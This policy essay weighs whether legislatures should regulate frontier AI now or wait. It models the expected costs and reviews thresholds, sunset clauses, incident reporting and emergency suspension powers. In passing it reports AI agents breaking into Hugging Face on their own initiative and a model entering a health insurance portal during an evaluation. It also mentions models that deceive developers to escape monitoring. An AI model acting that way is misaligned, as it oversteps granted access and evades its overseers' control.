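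The car is a good example. In May 2023, Booker recalled that New York had been holding commissions on horse manure when the car arrived and solved the problem. Tens of thousands of Americans now die on the roads each year, and several federal agencies regulate the car. Two that he named, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, were created in 1970, after the country had built its suburbs around driving. A legislator in 1910 could easily have changed how the country developed, but would have needed to foresee the suburbs.

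Both halves of the dilemma appear in the AI hearings. Amodei (2023) described the ignorance of the early stage in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, telling senators that it was not easy to learn what bad behaviour a system is capable of without releasing it widely. Marcus described the later stage, saying that Congress had acted too slowly on social media and that "many unfortunate decisions got locked in". By September 2026 the same was starting to happen with AI, since one of President Trump's reasons for opposing limits was the industry's importance to the stock market.

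The dilemma does not by itself favour either side. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. People who favour waiting can argue that a federal statute is among the hardest decisions to correct. Their opponents can say the same of publishing a model, since nobody can recall it once people have copied it. The choice therefore depends on which mistake would be harder to undo, and for the most dangerous models that is probably publication.

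Amodei also proposed reducing the ignorance by having legislators begin with nearer dangers that would "serve as practice", because he thought the risk of highly autonomous AI was too abstract for Congress to tackle directly. A country that had already built a system for testing models against biological misuse would have testers, methods and a legal basis when it faced the next danger, none of which it would gain by waiting.

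### What waiting costs

In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2023) asked Congress to regulate immediately, before AI systems caused "irreparable damage". If he is right about the damage, Hamilton's reassurance about lost good laws does not hold. A country can recover from most of what happens when a good law is a few years late, but not from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

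Supporters of waiting have two answers to the argument that irreversible harms justify acting quickly. The first is that most AI bills concern harms that courts or later laws can partly repair, such as discrimination or fraud, so the argument applies to only a few rules. The second is that a lost lead over China might also be irreversible, as Altman suggested when Welch asked him about the perils of a new agency. But anyone who gives the second answer accepts that irreversible losses deserve extra weight, and has to explain why a lost lead is more likely or worse than a catastrophe.

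Slow legislating can also leave old mistakes in place. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, before social media existed. Blumenthal told the May hearing that he had called for its abolition about fifteen years earlier, when people thought the idea completely unrealistic. The law was still in force when he spoke. Klobuchar said in July 2023 that lawmakers had acted "for maybe good reasons at the time and then didn't do anything", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

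Section 230 can be used to argue for either side. Congress passed it early, and it came to cover things Congress had not imagined, which is an argument for waiting. But the bigger failure was that Congress could not agree on how to amend the law once its problems were obvious, and a slow legislature makes that more likely.

A third objection is that Congress can take a long time over a measure without using that time to deliberate. Hamilton valued repeated examination of a measure by different people, but the licensing plan of 2023 got one hearing as an outline and no markup, so Congress never examined a text of it line by line. Altman made a similar point, that time alone would settle nothing, against the proposed six-month pause in training. If companies paused for six months, he asked, "do we pause for another six?"

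Defenders of Congress can point to the FRONTIER Act, which is far more precise than Blumenthal and Hawley's outline and benefited from three more years of work on testing. But its drafters could also draw on the state laws, and would have had less to learn from if every legislature had waited.

Congress's delay did not bring the stability that Publius hoped for. From Biden's order of October 2023 to Trump's accord of September 2026, presidents changed federal policy on testing frontier models four times, and Congress voted on none of the changes. When Congress fails to act, an official can set policy that a successor can reverse in a day.

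Executive orders are easier to remove than statutes, which someone who prefers flexible rules may see as an advantage when an order is bad. But good orders are just as easy to remove, and voluntary pledges bind only the companies that want to keep them.

Finally, if a legislature waits for a disaster, it may write the law in a panic. The quick rescue laws of 2008 and 2020 mainly spent money, but the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, expanded surveillance. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of that act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015. Madison thought a senate could defend the people against their own "temporary errors and delusions", but the Senate passed this act quickly and was then slow to undo the result.

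A law passed after a disaster is not necessarily a bad one. In autumn 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested it for safety, and no law required such tests. Congress had been arguing since 1933 over a bill to replace the drug law of 1906, and in June 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Marcus wanted to copy this review for AI. After five years of argument, Congress had drafts it could use when the deaths created a majority, but an earlier law might have prevented those deaths.

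### A model of waiting

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose a legislature can pass a law now or wait until the danger is clearer. Let

- $p$ be the chance that serious harm will occur unless a law prevents it;
- $L$ be the size of that harm;
- $C$ be the cost of a law that turns out to be needless;
- $q$ be the chance that a legislature which waits will still legislate in time.

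Assume that a timely law prevents the harm completely, and that the country pays $C$ only if it legislates early and the danger proves unreal. Acting now then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is unreal or if the legislature reacts in time, so its expected cost is $p(1-q)L$. Waiting is cheaper when

$$p(1-q)L < (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > 1 - \frac{(1-p)C}{pL}.$$

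If the chance of harm is 5 percent and the harm would be fifty times as bad as a needless law, we can set $p = 0.05$, $L = 1000$ and $C = 20$. The expected loss is $0.95 \times 20 = 19$ from acting now and $50(1-q)$ from waiting, where $q$ is the chance that the legislature reacts in time. The two are equal when $q = 0.62$, so waiting is better only if that chance is above 62 percent.

The next table changes one number at a time.

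| Change | Waiting is cheaper if $q$ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| $p = 0.01$ | 0 (always cheaper) |
| $p = 0.10$ | 0.82 |
| $p = 0.20$ | 0.92 |
| $L = 500$ | 0.24 |
| $L = 2000$ | 0.81 |
| $C = 10$ | 0.81 |
| $C = 40$ | 0.24 |
| $C = 60$ | 0 (always cheaper) |

Only the ratio of $C$ to $L$ matters, so doubling the harm has the same effect as halving the cost of the law. With that ratio at one to fifty, waiting is always cheaper if the chance of harm is below about 2 percent. The real disagreement may be over that chance. At Schumer's forum on catastrophic risk, some guests put the chance of catastrophe at zero and at least one put it in double digits. A guest who says zero should favor waiting even if Congress never acts, whereas one who says 10 percent should favor it only if Congress has more than an 80 percent chance of acting in time.

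Nobody knows $q$ either, and it probably differs from one danger to another. Congress reacted far faster to the crises of 2008 and 2020 than to the AI break-ins of summer 2026. A legislature has a chance to catch up with a harm that grows slowly and has visible victims, but an engineered pathogen might leave it no time to act, and $q$ would then be close to zero.

A generally slow legislature is less likely to react in time, which lowers $q$ and favors acting early. It also takes longer to repeal a needless law, which raises $C$ and favors waiting. Suppose slowness cuts $q$ from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises $C$ from 20 to 40, with the other starting numbers unchanged. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 15 to 30, and the expected loss from acting early rises from 19 to 38. Waiting is still the better choice, but both losses are about twice as large.

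### What the formula leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that a law works perfectly. Let $e_1$ be the share of the expected harm that an early law would prevent and $e_2$ the share that a later but timely law would prevent. Waiting is then cheaper when

$$p(e_1 - q\,e_2)L < (1-p)C.$$

If both laws prevent half the harm, the threshold for $q$ falls from 0.62 to 0.24, since there is less to gain from acting at all. Altman's point about learning implies that the later law would prevent more of the harm than the early one, so $e_2$ is larger than $e_1$. If the early law prevents half the harm and the later one 80 percent, waiting is the better choice as long as the legislature has more than a 15 percent chance of acting in time. Critics who expect a panicked law after a disaster believe the early law would prevent more. If the early law prevents 80 percent of the harm and the later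 one half, the threshold rises to 0.84.

The model also includes only two choices, but a legislature could spend a little on preparation, for example by drafting a bill, paying for research on testing or requiring companies to report incidents. With the starting numbers, raising $q$ by ten percentage points reduces the expected cost of waiting by 5, a quarter of the cost of a needless law. The drug bill of 1933 was this kind of preparation. People who favour waiting therefore have good reason to support such measures, unless the measures are likely to grow into the law they want to avoid.

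The formula has other omissions, some of which favor legislating early and others waiting. It ignores the smaller harms that people already suffer while Congress waits. It also ignores the cost of a law that proves necessary, though this hardly matters when $p$ is small. An early law could raise $p$ if it let a less careful country take the lead, which is one of the reasons Amodei gave for building AI despite its dangers. The people who pay $C$, mostly companies and their customers, are only some of the people who would suffer $L$.

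Extinction raises a different problem. If $L$ is large enough, the formula supports almost any law against almost any imaginable danger, however unlikely. Few people accept that conclusion in other fields, and it favors whoever describes the worst outcome. Capping $L$ would avoid this, but it requires deciding how much the survival of humanity is worth, and no hearing has settled that.

### The 2023 forecasts against later evidence

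If the dangers forecast in 2023 had failed to appear on time, waiting would look wiser. Amodei's forecast about biology is the easiest to check, because it had a date. He wrote in his testimony that the "substantial risk" would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* left out that condition, reporting that he had predicted malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. A forecast of what happens without safeguards is difficult to test once companies have added some.

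The companies became concerned near the start of his period, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice this kind of help.

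The best experiment on novices, however, did not show that AI helped them complete the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The share who finished the main sequence of tasks did not differ significantly, at 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without.

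Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completing the whole sequence. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered them slightly or helped them a lot. The results are evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a capable laboratory worker. They are weak evidence about trained biologists or models released a year later.

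Evidence on stronger models comes mainly from the companies that make them. Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Amodei had warned that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to attempt a large attack. Help for groups that already have money and skill is a serious but narrower danger. No randomized trial had tested novices with the models of 2026, so outsiders could not check whether AI had made many more people able to attempt such an attack.

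Amodei's forecast is therefore partly supported and largely untested. The absence of a known large-scale attack is only weak evidence against it. Suppose one person put the chance of an attack within a year at 50 percent, another put it at 5 percent, and an observer trusted them equally. After a year without an attack, the observer should still give the first person about a one-in-three chance of being right. Amodei forecast a capability, which need not lead to an attack in the same year, so the lack of an attack is even weaker evidence against him than this calculation suggests.

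The case for waiting looks fairly good on one danger Altman had worried about, AI's effect on the 2024 election. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. After the year's elections, Meta said that AI content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified on elections, politics and social topics, though Meta had an interest in that finding and counted only its own platforms.

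The witnesses of 2023 were closer to right about the risk of losing control of AI than about its timing. Amodei had expected misuse by people in his middle period and trouble from autonomous systems after that. In July 2026, within the middle period, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative. The damage was limited and nothing like the catastrophe that Bengio and Russell feared, but the incident showed that a legislature cannot rely on dangers arriving in the order that experts list them.

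None of this shows whether waiting was the right choice. Congress avoided the problems a bad licensing law would have caused, and no catastrophe followed, but a bad decision can still turn out well. With the starting numbers, there is a 95 percent chance that no harm occurs even if no law is ever passed. The companies also added safeguards without a federal law requiring them, which may be part of the reason there was no catastrophe. Amodei told the senators in 2023 that he was "worried about our ability to do this in time". Congress has still not passed a federal requirement, so events so far do not show how much time it had.

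## Laws designed to keep up with a changing technology

A legislature can regulate AI now and provide for the law to be updated as the technology changes. It can give someone else the job of revising the parts that go out of date fastest, such as a computation threshold. It can also set a date on which its own members must review the law. Several AI laws and bills contain provisions of this kind. They differ mainly in who may change the rules and what happens if nobody does.

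### Letting an agency move the threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the maker of a general-purpose model if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend that number when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a rule it writes under a power the legislators gave it. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend to six, and an objection from either blocks the change. Either can also take the power back at any time.

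The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. It can also add an individual model that falls below it, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, on grounds such as test results and the number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be included. Exceeding the threshold therefore creates only a presumption, so a badly chosen number does less damage than it would as a strict cutoff.

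The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce would have a narrower power, since that official could only raise the threshold. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the official must set the line where it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking gains in efficiency into account. Every two years the official must publish a decision on whether to change it. These criteria can conflict with the ban on lowering it. If developers need $r$ times less computation each year to reach the same capability, then after $t$ years a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only

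$$\frac{10^{26}}{r^{t}}.$$

With $r = 2$, that is 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years, a quarter of the original line.

The one-way rule can be defended. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed line with models that are ordinary by then, and the drafters may not have wanted an official to extend the law to companies Congress never considered. But the rule doesn't let officials correct the line if it leaves out companies the law should cover.

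The bill is more flexible about testing methods, which it would leave to independent organisations licensed by the Under Secretary to assess the largest developers. When applying, each organisation would propose its own methods and a plan for keeping them current, and it would lose its licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea and so has an interest in it, praised the bill for not freezing "a single testing method into statute".

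Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also wanted verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill does less to achieve this. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier that had assessed the model only if they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

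### Agency power since Loper Bright

A US agency's power to adapt a law depends on how judges read that law. From 1984, under the *Chevron* precedent, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they cannot defer to it merely because the text is unclear.

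Internet regulation shows how courts' treatment of agencies' legal interpretations has changed. In 2005 the Supreme Court relied on *Chevron* to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's view that cable broadband was an "information service", which largely freed it from regulation. The commission later reversed itself, changed back and reversed again. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, struck down the latest reversal because its judges read the statute differently. Courts would also rely on their own reading of the statute if an agency tried to stretch an old consumer or communications law to cover frontier models.

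Congress can still delegate decisions to agencies if it does so clearly. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that some statutes expressly ask an agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons. The FRONTIER Act uses this kind of wording when it tells the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety plans every year and update them as "necessary or appropriate". For the threshold, the bill uses the word "increase", which a judge would not read as permission to lower it, whatever the technical argument.

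Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would probably include stopping the development of AI models. Congress must also give the agency a principle to follow, but the Supreme Court has rarely struck down a law for lacking one. In June 2025 it upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies by six votes to three.

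Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that authority to constrain AI research must come from Congress, and that a flexible agency must also be fast. Ordinary rulemaking is slow because the agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would then take effect at least 180 days later, more than three times the median time a top model keeps its lead.

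### Reviews on a fixed date

California's SB 53 leaves the threshold to the legislature but requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria favour computation as the measure, because a company can plan how many operations to use but has to build a model to learn what it can do.

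The department's review guarantees only a proposal, because changing a definition takes a bill passed by both chambers and signed by the governor. The proposal is still useful, since legislators would not have to notice the problem themselves or wait for a scandal. California's department may only recommend a lower threshold, and the federal official could raise the threshold but not lower it. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, in either direction.

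### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. The section of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency used to collect telephone records had such a clause, and Congress renewed the section several times. In 2015 opponents of bulk collection refused to renew it again without changes. The section lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored the power without bulk collection.

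The section expired again in March 2020. Both chambers voted that spring to renew it, but they passed different versions and never agreed on one, so it stayed lapsed. An expiry date can force a compromise, but it can also let a law disappear because of a dispute over details.

The effect of an expiry date depends on which clause it applies to. In the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, the block on state laws would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress had failed to agree on a renewal, the states would have regained their powers. If the companies' safety duties had an expiry date, the same failure would end those duties, so a company that disliked them could get rid of them by delaying the vote. People who want strict rules should therefore want an expiry date on preemption but not on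 the duties.

Renewal would also have to pass through the usual stages. Saxena reports that the June draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so it was split into 11. In July, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". A deadline would add urgency but would not reduce the number of committees.

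### Incident reports

Incident reporting requirements give legislators facts about every company they cover, as well as forecasts from witnesses invited by a committee chair. From 2027, California's emergency services office must send the legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of stolen or tampered models, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

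Duties to report incidents can stall on definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, the government still had not settled how serious an incident must be to require a report. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's model entered the Australian health insurance portal while looking for answers during an evaluation. A company in that position could argue that it never lost control, because the model was pursuing its assigned task.

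Reports also depend on what a company chooses to notice, so reports from employees matter too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have protected whistleblowers. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped this protection but kept a confidential channel open to any "member of the public". Employees could use the channel, but the act would not protect them if their employer found out and retaliated.

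### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Changing the rules takes months, which may be too slow for a sudden danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, claims that the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". A reader replied that no law allows this. The reader is probably right about a general slowdown, since Biden used an old statute to demand reports, a much smaller step than stopping work. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating AI, argues that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to build the institutions it needs.

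Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model in advance. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could use the power only if there were a "present or impending" risk that the model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

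The Secretary needs a written finding of fact to issue a final order, plus a technical assessment if the department has published a method for one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, and in an emergency the Secretary can issue one without warning. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing before an officer the Secretary may choose. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

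A provisional order can last 45 days, almost as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead, so a company could lose most of that time to a mistaken order. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, no judge would examine the evidence for it. But holding a full hearing first would leave a dangerous model running for a month or more.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but if the Secretary did not act, no other federal official could impose such a restriction.

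Fathom objects that the power comes too late and wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the official in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before using emergency authority. Unlike section 8, it also covers the danger that shutting down a system could disrupt critical infrastructure.

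### Amodei's waiting period and checkpoints

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 would apply before any emergency. They include the power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, and a company that complied with the new rules could still be sued for harm, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar system of checkpoints from his September essay, in which a model that reached a given capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

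The main difference from section 8 is that a checkpoint would require the developer to show that its model was safe enough, rather than requiring the Secretary of Commerce to show that a catastrophe was imminent. It would stop more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, especially while the science of testing is weak. The Business Times' report on the plan mentions no route of appeal, which a statute would have to add.

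The proposal would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before any new model helps build its successors, whether or not the model has been found dangerous. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. The wait would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. By the same calculation, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year.

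Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan had a single point of failure, the regulator, and would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. The first objection applies to any power to stop a company, and short time limits and court review only partly answer it. The second has been a common complaint since Marcus warned of regulatory capture in 2023, though Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, made the opposite complaint, that slowing down is not enough.

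The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may be a further obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They call classifying AI research as secret a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication, which courts very rarely allow. They cite the Atomic Energy Act, under which the government restricts information about nuclear weapons, as a precedent for the procedure. A waiting period before a company uses its own model is probably easier to defend, because it does not stop anyone from publishing.

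### A model just under the line

Suppose one company trains Model A with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains Model B with 1.1 × 10²⁶. Both get the same scores on every test, including tests of whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. This is realistic, since by Epoch's estimates GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with far less computation. Only Model B is above the American threshold. The table shows what would happen to Model A.

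| Provision | Does it reach Model A? |
|---|---|
| EU threshold | Yes; A used nearly ten times 10²⁵ operations |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act thresholds | No, unless later fine-tuning takes A over the line |
| FRONTIER Act threshold update | No; the threshold can only rise |
| SB 53 annual review | Only if the legislature then passes a bill |
| Expiry date | Not directly; Congress could lower the line when it renewed the law |
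| FRONTIER Act incident reports | No; they cover only models above the line |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | No, with one exception for copies |
| Amodei's checkpoints | Yes, if the law required someone to test A |

Fine-tuning counts toward the threshold in both American texts, so another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2 percent of the original amount, would put Model A over it. A company that wanted to stay outside the law could stop just below the threshold. Even if it also built a larger model that was covered, the safety plan it had to publish would apply only to the larger one.

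California's review could lead to a law that covers Model A, but slowly. If Model A came out in February 2027, the next recommendation would be due by January 2028. A bill that moved as quickly as SB 53 would then take effect in January 2029, 23 months after the model's release. If the lead changed every seven weeks, about 14 models would have held it by then.

The exception for emergency orders covers any model, whatever its size, that is developed after the order and trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. If the Secretary suspended Model B, its maker could not avoid the order by training a smaller copy. But the order would not bind a rival acting independently, even if the rival had used the same method.

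Checkpoints based on capability best match the danger, but regulators cannot know a model's capability until someone tests it, so the law still has to say who must test. A legislature could require testing above a low computation threshold, since a company can check in advance whether a model will cross it, and use the results to decide which models carry the heavier duties. The EU's arrangement is close to this, because its threshold is low and the Commission can consider other evidence.

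### Technical advice to Congress

Since *Loper Bright*, Congress has had to foresee more of what an agency will need to change when writing a statute. Until 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment helped it with such questions. The office cost about $20 million a year and produced some 750 studies in all. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. Its reports set out options without recommending one, which helped it stay useful to both parties. Full studies often took more than a year, and critics in 1995 complained that they arrived too late for the debates they were meant to inform.

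Congress has not created a direct replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which mainly audits federal spending, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the nonprofit TechCongress places technologists in their offices. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the Office of Technology Assessment, but the final spending law left it out. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on whether licensed verifiers have enough capacity and are independent of the industry.

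There is little evidence that advice changes laws. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment reported little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so people who already wanted it may have used the study to argue for it.

Experiments elsewhere give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Attending made a mayor's town about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned members of a US state legislature to briefings on pending bills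 and found that the briefings affected which bills they cosponsored. But reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and cosponsoring a bill does not bring it to the floor.

Britain's Parliament has had a science and technology office since 1989, and the European Parliament has had a similar service since 1987. Members of both could get expert briefings on AI, but only the EU passed a law on frontier models.
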